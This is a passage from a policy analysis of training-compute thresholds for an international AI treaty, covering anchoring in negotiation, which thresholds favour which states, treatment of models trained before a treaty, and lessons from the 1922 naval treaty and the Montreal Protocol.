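*First Offers as Anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three negotiation experiments on anchoring. In one, business students bargained over a pharmaceutical plant. The seller could otherwise get $17 million by selling off the equipment, and the buyer could build a new plant for $25 million, so any price between these figures would benefit both. Whichever side made the first offer tended to get the better price. This advantage disappeared when the other side focused on its own target or on the worst price its opponent would accept.

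Orr and Guthrie (2006) combined the results of many such studies in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*. They found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening number and the outcome. The effect was weaker when negotiators had more experience or information.

Treaty negotiators would have expertise, but it may not protect them completely. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) sent estate agents and students to value a house in Arizona. Everyone got the same information except for the asking price, which the researchers varied.

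| | Average valuation when the asking price was $65,900 | Average valuation when the asking price was $83,900 | Share of the $18,000 difference that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents | $67,811 | $75,190 | 41% |
| Students | $63,571 | $72,196 | 48% |

The agents were almost as susceptible as the students, and most did not name the asking price among the things they had considered. This suggests that a government's technical advisers could be anchored without noticing.

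The students bargained over one price in one sitting, so their results don't show how much a first offer would move a treaty. A government would spend months analysing each proposal, give its delegates written instructions, and need its legislature to approve the result. It would also compare every number with its own developers' plans, which is close to the exercise that removed the effect in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments. But houses and factories have market values to check a price against. Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and people probably rely more on a number they have been given when they have little else to go on.

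The SALT II missile talks are one real case consistent with anchoring. The final ceiling of 2,250 launchers was much closer to the Vladivostok figure than to the deeper cuts President Carter had proposed. But Soviet interests in keeping existing missiles could explain this equally well.

### Whom does each figure favour?

A government with a threshold in domestic law has reasons to want the treaty to use the same one. Its companies already keep the necessary records, its officials know how to apply the rule, and its legislature would not have to reopen the debate. A matching treaty would also put the same duties on foreign competitors, whereas a higher threshold would let some of them escape rules that home developers still faced. A lower threshold would require the government to regulate companies it had promised to leave alone.

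This gives the EU a reason to prefer 10^25. A threshold at that level would require American and Chinese developers to follow, wherever they operate, roughly the same rules that European law applies to anyone selling models in Europe. If the threshold were 10^26, a European developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a training run would have duties at home that a competitor in Seoul or Abu Dhabi with a run of the same size would not have.

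South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is easier on its own developers. LG's largest model probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, so the law covers none of the country's known models, and its threshold is more than ten times the compute any of them used. South Korea may have copied the American number. Either way, accepting 10^25 in a treaty would be a concession, at least once its new frontier project is running.

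Washington's preferred threshold is harder to predict because 10^26 now exists only in state law, and the federal government could ignore it. American companies and politicians are divided. Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted also uses 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

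Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises his argument that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a low threshold would protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Liu Dian made the same complaint about safety audits on behalf of Chinese newcomers, which suggests that smaller developers may dislike a low threshold wherever they are.

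Anthropic replies that the lower threshold would probably affect it more than most other developers because it trains models more efficiently. A company that needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model is covered at either threshold, while one that gets the same result with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is covered only at 10^25. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though Anthropic can afford the paperwork more easily than a start-up.

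Even if states agreed on a number, the method of counting compute could favour one side. According to Epoch AI, the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but Biden's executive order did not. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is unusually high. A model with the same proportion of synthetic data compute and 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training would total about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP under the European method, but would fall below 10^26 under the American one. States that relied heavily on synthetic data would have reason to accept the American figure and the American method together.

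### What would a trigger at 10^26 have missed?

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This gave negotiators a reason to doubt the 10^26 threshold. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, so a broader definition of training compute would not put those models above the threshold.

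Under a treaty trigger at 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could therefore have trained more than half of that year's Claude releases without review. California's law has a similar gap. The National Law Review explains that developers must publish a transparency report for each new model above the threshold, which leaves out the smaller models the same company releases.

The seriousness of the gap depends on which models fell into it, and Anthropic did not name them. Replying to backslashN, a commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, guessed that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 took more than 10^26 FLOP, while several earlier Opus models took less. If so, a trigger at that level would have caught the strongest models by the end of the year, but it would have missed some that were at the frontier when they came out, which is when a reviewer would most want to see them.

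McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. A cap at 10^26 would then not restrain that developer, though it might still restrain less efficient ones.

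Better training methods are the main reason a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Suppose officials had chosen 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 to cover the capabilities a training run of that size could then produce. Reason Foundation cites a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, at which rate a run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP could produce the same capabilities three years later. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, 3.7 × 10^24 would be enough, and at the sixfold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues, only 4.6 × 10^23. To keep covering the same capabilities, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of roughly 5 to 200 over those three years.

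Changes in training also make the operation count less informative. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which probably added reasoning training that used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. A threshold based on total operations counts reasoning training the same as any other training.

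Distillation causes a different problem, because most rules count the compute used to train the new model but not the stronger model it learned from. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for today's models, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a student at 6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the savings may well be smaller for frontier models.

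The number of models above the threshold keeps growing, and Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss important ones. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and updating the threshold regularly. The AI Act already provides for such updates.

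States could easily disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower one, such as more efficient algorithms, and reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers are harmless or a growing burden on small developers. A government could find a reasonable argument for whichever change suited its companies.

California's latest proposals put less weight on compute. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that would cover all AI companies and for a power to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. It mentions no FLOP figure.

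Anthropic's disclosure also changes the payoff example. The licensing table uses an assumed figure of 3 × 10^26 for the leader's largest run. If the figure is instead 8 × 10^25, a trigger at 10^26 covers nobody and every state's payoff is zero. At 10^25 the three most advanced states each get 0.05 and the state far behind gets 0.25, so all four prefer the lower trigger. The near rival and the fast follower had preferred 10^26 only because it subjected the leader, but not them, to review. This result holds only if the leader has no larger runs, which Anthropic's statement does not establish because it covers only "most" of its models.

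### The case for 10^24

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure and a hundredth of California's. MIRI explains why nobody can calculate how much compute is dangerous. Researchers can predict how a model's loss falls as compute grows, but they cannot reliably predict real-world abilities from loss. The loss predictions also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving.

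MIRI then compares setting the cap too low, which would deprive people of useful models, with setting it too high, which could allow a model that nobody can contain. It likens the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away, and who should therefore brake hard. It also sees signs that the danger may be close. AI companies had said they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

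This reasoning supports a low cap but not 10^24 in particular, since it could also support 10^23. MIRI chose its number by looking at existing models that it considers safe. The cap is a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU chose its figure in much the same way, placing it just below GPT-4, but it wanted to examine the models above the line, while MIRI wants to prevent them.

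A limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves a safety margin of only a factor of four below DeepSeek-R1's training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match R1's training after about 15 months, which is within the one to two years that MIRI allows for its agreement to come into force. Developers might therefore be able to legally train models stronger than the ones used to set the limit by the day the treaty takes effect.

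To stop this from continuing, MIRI would restrict research and let monitored runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. It acknowledges that the world would still be betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the old methods, and that 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, is not enough with illegally developed methods.

One reader of MIRI's explanation warned that policymakers might dismiss the proposal because its threshold is far below what current law treats as frontier AI, though the same reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen the existing figures for political feasibility rather than safety. The reply was that MIRI had concentrated on the safety analysis for that reason. Another reader thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. No inspectorate could prevent that, so the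 reader wanted a plan that did not depend on preventing it. If that estimate is right, it is an equally strong objection to every threshold discussed here, including 10^24.

MIRI says it is not tied to its numbers, which leaves room for bargaining. Even a government that would never accept a threshold of 10^24 FLOP could use it as an opening offer against 10^26. Averaging the exponents gives a compromise of 10^25, while averaging the amounts gives about 5 × 10^25. The fast follower's run of 2 × 10^25 in the payoff example would exceed the first compromise but not the second.

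## What happens to models trained before the treaty takes effect?

A cap on training stops states from building new models above the threshold, but some states will already have such models. If the treaty exempts existing models, which lawyers call grandfathering, those states keep an advantage that others are barred from acquiring. Whether the treaty includes this exemption can matter as much as where it sets the threshold.

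Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the leading state already has a model trained with 10^26. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a hundredfold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77, which is about 17 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Raising the cap to 10^25 would improve the best new model by only 0.39. Better algorithms would let a run of 10^24 match the old model. This would take about two and a half years if efficiency grows sixfold a year, or about four years if it grows threefold. A treaty that also restricts research on algorithms could preserve the gap for much longer.

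The payoff example ignored this advantage because it counted only new training runs.

### Four rules for existing models

| Rule | Who gains | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | States with the strongest models and most chips | Easy to apply, but allows unlimited further training | Anyone could train a public model past the cap |
| Exemption with limits on further training | States with the strongest models, though their lead grows more slowly | Enforceable in monitored data centres | Nobody can stop their use, and small retraining runs are hard to detect |
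| Later compliance date | Developers that need time to adapt | Suits duties such as testing; under a cap, only delays withdrawal | Works only if someone is responsible for the model |
| Withdrawal | States without such models, relative to the leaders | Companies can close services but cannot prove they deleted every copy | Practically impossible |

A full exemption for models trained before the treaty could defeat the cap, because a developer could keep training an old model indefinitely instead of starting a new one. If the model's weights (its parameters) are public, anyone could do the same. For example, a company in any country could download DeepSeek-R1 and train it with another 10^26 FLOP.

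Withdrawing existing models above the cap would limit every state's best lawful model to the cap, so lagging states have the most reason to ask for it. States that rent such models from the leader would also lose access to them. A company can shut down a service quickly, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but inspectors can't confirm that no copy of a model survives.

Models trained before the treaty would be harder to withdraw than battleships were under the 1922 naval treaty. That treaty's official text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), gave navies six months to make condemned ships unfit for war and another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. Nobody can do this to an open-weight model that people around the world have already downloaded. A withdrawal rule would therefore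 deprive governments that obeyed it of their closed models, while anyone who ignored it could keep using open ones.

### How Scher and colleagues would treat existing models

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues uses the second rule. In mid-2025 they counted 50 to 100 models trained above their cap of 10^24 FLOP. They expected many of these to have public weights, and concluded that a treaty could not stop people from using them but could stop large modifications.

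Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any further training of an AI created before the agreement took effect counts as post-training, and no post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP. The earlier annotated draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same definition and limits. Scher and colleagues would also require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and such a run could use only methods on an approved list. Developers could make smaller changes freely.

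At MIRI's estimated price, 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000. That is 2.5% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and 0.1% of a 10^26 FLOP run, but even that much might allow large improvements. If reasoning training like o1's takes up to 10% as much compute as pre-training, a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP could need up to 10^24 FLOP, so the training might or might not fit under the limit.

The draft also limits each run separately and does not mention adding successive runs together. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 would total almost 10^24, though inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones.

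These terms favour the owners of closed models. American companies could keep running theirs for customers, and other members could get access to them only if the owners agreed. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models, so exempting these would benefit American developers too. An owner could also use a strong old model to generate training data for new models below the cap. Inspectors could block this in runs above 10^22, because the approved list covers ways of generating data.

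The safety of an exemption depends on the models it covers. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. They accepted this risk because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up that research much. Developers now use AI for part of their research, so a treaty signed today would exempt models that are more dangerous. It might have to require monitoring of how people use them, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

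Inspectors could probably enforce the limit on further training in large data centres. One method would be to restrict the speed of connections between chips, since training needs faster connections than running a finished model does.

Enforcement would be much weaker elsewhere. A hundred H100s at 50% utilisation would reach 10^23 FLOP in 23 days, and the 16 that the draft leaves unmonitored would take about five months. Both clusters are far below the size that outsiders can usually detect. Koopmanschap and Barten add that hundreds of thousands of AI chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Anyone with one of these clusters and a downloaded open-weight model could break the limit without the original developer's help.

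### The EU's later deadline

A later compliance date suits laws that require steps a developer can take after training, such as testing a model or documenting it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that a modified version gets the same extra time if both it and the original were on the market before the cut-off.

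Some duties are hard to meet even with two more years. For example, a developer may no longer have full records of its training data. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that EU guidelines don't require developers to retrain old models or make them "unlearn" data where this is impossible or disproportionately difficult. Developers must disclose and justify such cases.

A treaty with a licensing trigger could copy this arrangement by giving developers two years to test their existing models and submit them for review. A grace period wouldn't bring an existing model under a compute cap, because the developer can't reduce the compute already used to train it. It would only postpone the model's withdrawal, giving customers time to switch and letting the owner preserve some of its advantage by distilling the model into a smaller replacement.

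The same article of the AI Act has a different rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The cut-off for this exemption was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved it to whatever day the high-risk rules begin to apply, so postponing the rules also exempts more systems.

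The EU's cut-off for general-purpose models depends on when a developer put the model on the market, while the cut-off in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty depends on when the model was created. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as on the market once it is first available in the EU, including through internal use essential to a product or service. A finished model that a laboratory was only storing in August 2025 therefore got no extra time to comply. Under the draft treaty, a secret model would qualify as long as it existed by the cut-off.

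Under another Commission rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times the draft treaty's limit on further training. The EU rule only determines who has these duties, but as a treaty limit, a fixed share would favour the leader. The owner of a 10^26 FLOP model could add 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the owner of a 10^24 FLOP model could add only 3.3 × 10^23.

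### The rush before a cut-off

If a treaty exempts every model that exists when it takes effect, developers have a reason to train as much as they can before then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute allows one to two years before its agreement applies. If the leader's largest run grew fourfold each year, it would rise in that time from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to between 1.2 × 10^27 and 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The treaty might then begin with models far stronger than those that prompted the talks. The leader would gain most because it has the most chips, but every follower would want to train at least one model above the threshold before the treaty takes effect.

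The rush could include training runs that developers cannot finish before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues' draft does not explain how to treat a half-trained model. Its developer could argue that the version saved on the last day before the treaty counts as an existing AI, which it may keep using and train a little further.

Some projects may be meant only for bargaining. The naval history site Navy General Board reports that Britain formalised orders for new warships a few weeks before the 1921 Washington conference purely to have something to trade away. The Treasury had no intention of paying for them. A government preparing for AI talks could similarly announce a huge training run just to offer to cancel it in exchange for concessions.

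Negotiators can discourage a rush by backdating the cut-off. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no state could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state by hurrying its first test. The naval treaty let navies replace an aircraft carrier early only if it had existed or been under construction on the day the conference opened. It also listed by name the battleships each navy could keep, so starting another during the talks gained a navy nothing unless the others agreed to add it.

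An AI treaty could list exempt models in the same way, but it would need proof of their age, since the date on a file is easy to fake. On the day talks open, developers could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from its file. The fingerprint would later show that the file existed by that day and had not changed since, without revealing its contents. The treaty could then exempt only models whose fingerprints were deposited that day.

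Backdating can give a government a new reason to let the talks fail. A developer that starts a large run during the talks has broken no law, but under a backdated treaty its government may have to make it give up a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Governments could also agree to an interim freeze, promising not to start any training run above the proposed threshold while they negotiate. The nuclear powers' pause in testing during their talks broke down almost two years before they signed the 1963 treaty. An AI freeze would have to begin before any inspectors were in place. It would also give states with no large runs planned a reason to prolong the talks, so the leading state would probably insist on an end date.

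A milder step is for governments to tell each other about large training runs in advance. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China start doing this well before any cap. It would not prevent a rush to train models before the cap, but it would give both governments warning of one.

### How one battleship led to four more

The 1922 naval treaty shows how large the consequences of a single exemption can be. The American plan would have scrapped Japan's new battleship Mutsu as unfinished. Japan objected that the Mutsu was already in service, according to a newspaper's conference report in the Papers Past archive. The Japanese navy had commissioned it on 24 October 1921, less than three weeks before the conference opened.

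By mid-December Japan had accepted the 60% ratio without conditions, but its chief delegate, Admiral Kato, pleaded to keep the Mutsu because feeling about it was so strong in Japan. Another press report in Papers Past describes a long meeting at which Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, agreed to let Japan keep the ship. Balfour insisted that the ratio stay the same and that Japan scrap older ships to make up for the Mutsu. The United States and Britain received new ships in return.

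| Country | Newer ships it could keep or build | Older ships it had to scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mutsu | Older tonnage to balance it |
| United States | Two already under construction | North Dakota and Delaware |
| Britain | Two not yet begun | Thunderer, King George V, Ajax and Centurion |

Navy General Board traces all five of the newer ships to Japan's determination to keep the Mutsu. Exempting the Mutsu, which already existed, led Britain to build two new ships. Even with these, Britain's total tonnage was due to fall from 580,450 to 558,950 once it had scrapped the four older ships.

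A similar exchange over AI could be more dangerous. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP but lets the leading state keep a model trained with 10^26. The near rival, whose best model took 2 × 10^25, might demand permission for one run of 10^26 to match it, and the fast follower could then ask for the same. The treaty would then authorise the training it was supposed to prevent. Deleting older models in return would do little to offset this, since nobody could verify the deletion.

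The naval powers had agreed on a fixed ratio, so an extra ship for Japan almost automatically meant extra ships for the others. A cap on training sets no such ratio, so rivals might accept something other than a matching training run. But they would be unlikely to let the leader keep its model without getting something in return.

Exemptions also weakened the naval treaty's rule against improving old ships, which resembles a limit on further training of existing models. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to a ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but they could not change its main guns or side armour. However, the treaty let France and Italy fit larger guns and thicker armour, and it let Britain finish armour changes it had already begun on the Renown. A developer might similarly ask to finish a round of post-training that was under way when an AI treaty's limit took effect.

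## Which terms could bring states with opposed interests to one number?

A government might accept a threshold it dislikes if the treaty also gives it computer chips, votes, more time or a chance to renegotiate the threshold later. Such terms matter most in a treaty meant to last, because the longer a deal binds a state, the more the state gains by holding out for a better one.

### Why lasting deals are harder to reach

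Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, splits cooperation into two problems. States must first choose one of several deals that they would all prefer to no deal, and then they must keep it. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal is easier to keep, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But choosing the deal is harder, because better terms would last longer and so are more worth holding out for.

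In the simplest version of the model there are two possible deals, and each state waits for the other to give in. If neither does so at once, the average delay in years is

delay = (x − y) / (r × (1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)))

In Fearon's example, a deal yields a total benefit of 1 a year, all of which goes to the state whose preferred deal is adopted. Each state loses 5 a year while there is no deal. If both states discount the future at 10% a year, the delay before a deal averages one year. The average delay rises to two years at a discount rate of 5% and five years at 2%.

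These are the slowest outcomes the model allows. Fearon also concedes that theory gives no clear answer once states can offer compromises. An AI threshold allows many compromises, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, unless a preference for round numbers limits the choice to 10^25 or 10^26.

Fearon supports the argument with examples rather than a systematic test. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, argued in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. An American government that expects its lead in AI to grow could reason the same way.

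The US–China deals of autumn 2026 were either short or vague. In September the two leaders extended a trade truce by two months (Associated Press). In November they agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Fearon expects states to make vague commitments when they cannot monitor firm ones, though the leaders may simply have wanted something to announce.

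### A permanent treaty with a temporary number

A scheduled review makes the initial threshold less important. Suppose a state would gain one unit of benefit a year from getting the threshold it wants, and discounts the future at 5% a year. Getting that threshold permanently is worth 20 units, but getting it for two years, until a review, is worth only 1.9.

The first number may well survive its review, though. If each review has an 80% chance of leaving it unchanged, winning the first argument is worth about 7, so a state that expects the number to last will still fight hard over it.

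Each review also gives states another chance to hold out. If the cap lapses without a new agreement, a leader that prefers no cap only has to wait, while if it stays in force by default, the states it favours can block any change. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal for a yearly meeting in Geneva to review the threshold, and note that Heim and Koessler would consider revisions every couple of months. Reviews that frequent would lower the stakes of each one, but developers would struggle to plan a large training run around them.

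The treaty could set a temporary threshold but make inspections and penalties permanent. The whole treaty should not expire at each review, because states that expect it to end soon have less reason to obey it.

### Six terms and the states they might win over

| Term | Most likely to win over | Most likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing trigger with a higher cap above it | Leading state | States that want the leader cut further |
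| Cap that rises on a fixed schedule | Leading state, ambitious followers | Governments that most fear catastrophe |
| Later dates for some groups | Fast followers, states far behind | Leading state, near rival |
| Access to licensed models | States far behind that rent AI | Near rival, if it offers its own models |
| Easier chip controls | Near rival | Leading state |
| Votes on the licensing body | Fast followers, states far behind | Leading state and near rival, unless they can block decisions |

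A treaty with two tiers, a licensing trigger and a higher cap, lets negotiators trade one threshold against the other. In the payoff example, a cap at 10^25 lowers the leading state's payoff by 0.72. A licensing trigger at 10^25 with a cap at 10^26 lowers it by only 0.28, so the leading state might accept the lower trigger in return for the higher cap. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed has a further tier, in which only a joint international laboratory may train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10^25.

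A fixed schedule avoids repeated arguments over the number but raises the stakes of the first. Advocates disagree about which way the number should move. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they keep covering only a few frontier systems, while many treaty proposals would lower them because better algorithms need less compute. If the leader's plans grow fourfold a year and the cap stays at 10^26, the leader's loss from the cap grows from 0.33 to 0.60 after one year and 0.78 after two. If the cap also rises fourfold a year, the loss stays at 0.33, but the treaty only delays each of the leader's largest runs by about nine and a half months.

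Giving a near rival access to more chips could harm the leader less under a cap than without one, because the rival could not lawfully use the extra chips for a training run above the cap. The rival could still use them to run finished models or do research.

### How the Montreal Protocol won over reluctant countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined several of these terms. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the best known being chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics. Rich countries first agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998.

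Under the original *Article 5* of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the UN Environment Programme, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years, but could not exceed that level in the meantime. China used about 0.04 kilograms per person in 1986, so it could have increased its use roughly sevenfold, to nearly the American total.

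The delay was not enough to bring in India and China, which had almost 40% of the world's people. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), both countries insisted on adequate financial help. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million for India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

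The fund's rules also gave its recipients power. Developing and developed countries each hold seven seats on its executive committee, and if consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of each group. A later version of UNEP's *Article 5* states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the promised money and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help is inadequate can notify the other parties. They may not start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the case.

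States that stayed out also faced trade restrictions. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and the parties later banned exports to non-members too. The parties also threatened to restrict products made with CFCs, which worried South Korea, whose electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989. South Korea joined in 1992, possibly because of the threat, which was never carried out. A year later, the parties decided that restricting these products was impractical because inspectors often could not tell whether a factory had used CFCs.

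Of today's members, 57 had joined before the London meeting and about 130 had joined by the end of 1993, according to InforMEA, a UN treaty database. Membership is now practically universal. Some of the growth came from new countries, such as those that emerged from Yugoslavia. The OECD could not separate the effects of money, trade limits and public concern, but it judged the fund critical for India and China. After they joined, the trade limits put more pressure on the remaining non-members because, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains, the market open to non-members shrank with each new member.

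The Montreal Protocol's reviews also succeeded in tightening its limits. When the parties agree to speed up an existing phase-out, the change binds all of them after six months, without new ratifications. They used this power to turn a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 into an almost complete phase-out by the end of 1995. Adding a new chemical does require ratification, which was much slower. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty but only 72 had ratified the 1992 amendment. An AI treaty could similarly let members change the threshold's number quickly but require ratification to change the unit it is measured in.

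### Where the comparison fails

Each review of the Montreal Protocol was easier because countries wanted refrigerators rather than the CFCs in them, and because industry found substitutes faster and more cheaply than it had predicted. Governments in an AI race, however, want the dangerous capability itself.

The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries was tolerable because ozone damage depends on total use. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95% in China and 193% in India, but their combined increase was only about 7% of the reduction in the United States and the European Union. With AI, a single model trained in an exempt country could cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. If a state's largest training run grew fourfold each year, it would also be about a million times larger after ten years, so an AI treaty could offer a delay of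 two or three years at most.

A test of consumption per person would give odd results as well. With 1.12 million frontier chips, China has about 0.8 for every thousand people. The UAE would have about 16 per thousand from the first phase of its campus alone. China, the near rival, might therefore qualify for extra time while the UAE, a fast follower, did not. A test based on a country's largest cluster would reflect the danger better.

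The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 and pressed for international controls, but today it opposes global governance of AI. It also supplies most of the chips that other countries would lose by staying out of the treaty. If it refused to join, the members could withhold little from it except chipmaking equipment, materials and memory. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy even in a climate treaty.

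AI also involves much larger sums than the Multilateral Fund handled. The fund's budgets up to 1999 totaled about $1.3 billion, before adjusting for inflation. South Korea's government alone plans to spend more than twice that on its frontier AI project.

A minor clause of the Montreal Protocol might transfer well to an AI treaty. It lets members import from a non-member that obeys the rules and reports its data. A country that refuses to sign on principle, as India refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could still qualify for chips by complying and reporting.

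### An illustrative package

The package below uses the planned runs and weights from the payoff example, where a cap at 10^26 FLOP restricts only the leader at first. All four plans grow fourfold a year, and the members review the numbers after two years. The state far behind rents the leader's models, so it loses a little when the leader slows down.

Each row adds a term to those above it and gives each state's total payoff, compared with no treaty. The values of the concessions are invented.

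| Term added | Leading state | Near rival | Fast follower | State far behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensing trigger at 10^25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2. Cap at 10^26, rising fourfold a year | −0.28 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 3. Inspections and guaranteed minerals | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| 4. Chips for the near rival | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| 5. Access to licensed models | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

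All four states accept the licensing trigger, but the leader rejects the cap. To regain the leader's support, the near rival opens its data centres to inspectors and guarantees supplies of rare earths. The leader gains 0.45 from these concessions and the near rival loses 0.45, partly because inspectors may find smuggled chips. Each of the other two states also loses 0.05 from inspections.

Now the near rival wants to leave, so the leader sells it chips for monitored data centres. The sale leaves the near rival 0.2 better off and the leader 0.1 worse off. The state far behind then joins in return for guaranteed access to licensed models, which is worth 0.1 to it.

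A single change could drive any of the four away:

| Change | State that leaves | Its new payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The cap stays at 10^26 | Leading state, after a year | −0.20 |
| The leader withholds the chips | Near rival | −0.07 |
| A limit on chip imports cuts the follower's largest run to a third | Fast follower | −0.14 |
| The leader withholds access to its models | State far behind | −0.05 |

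The leader would also leave if it saw more than about a 7% chance that the licensing body would refuse it a licence while approving its rivals. The Multilateral Fund's voting rule could reduce that fear. If a refusal needed two-thirds of each group of seven, the leader and two allies in its group could block any refusal, including a justified one. If reviews of the leader and the near rival became a formality that added nothing to safety, the leader's payoff from the trigger alone would fall from 0.05 to −0.05.

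The package is also weak as a safety measure. Its rising cap would slow the largest runs by less than a year and then let them grow as fast as before. Members could use the delay for matched safety research, if inspectors could verify the research. MIRI would still consider these numbers far too high. A fixed cap would do more for safety, but by the second year the leader would need concessions worth nearly half a point more.

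### Exempt states and chips that cannot come back

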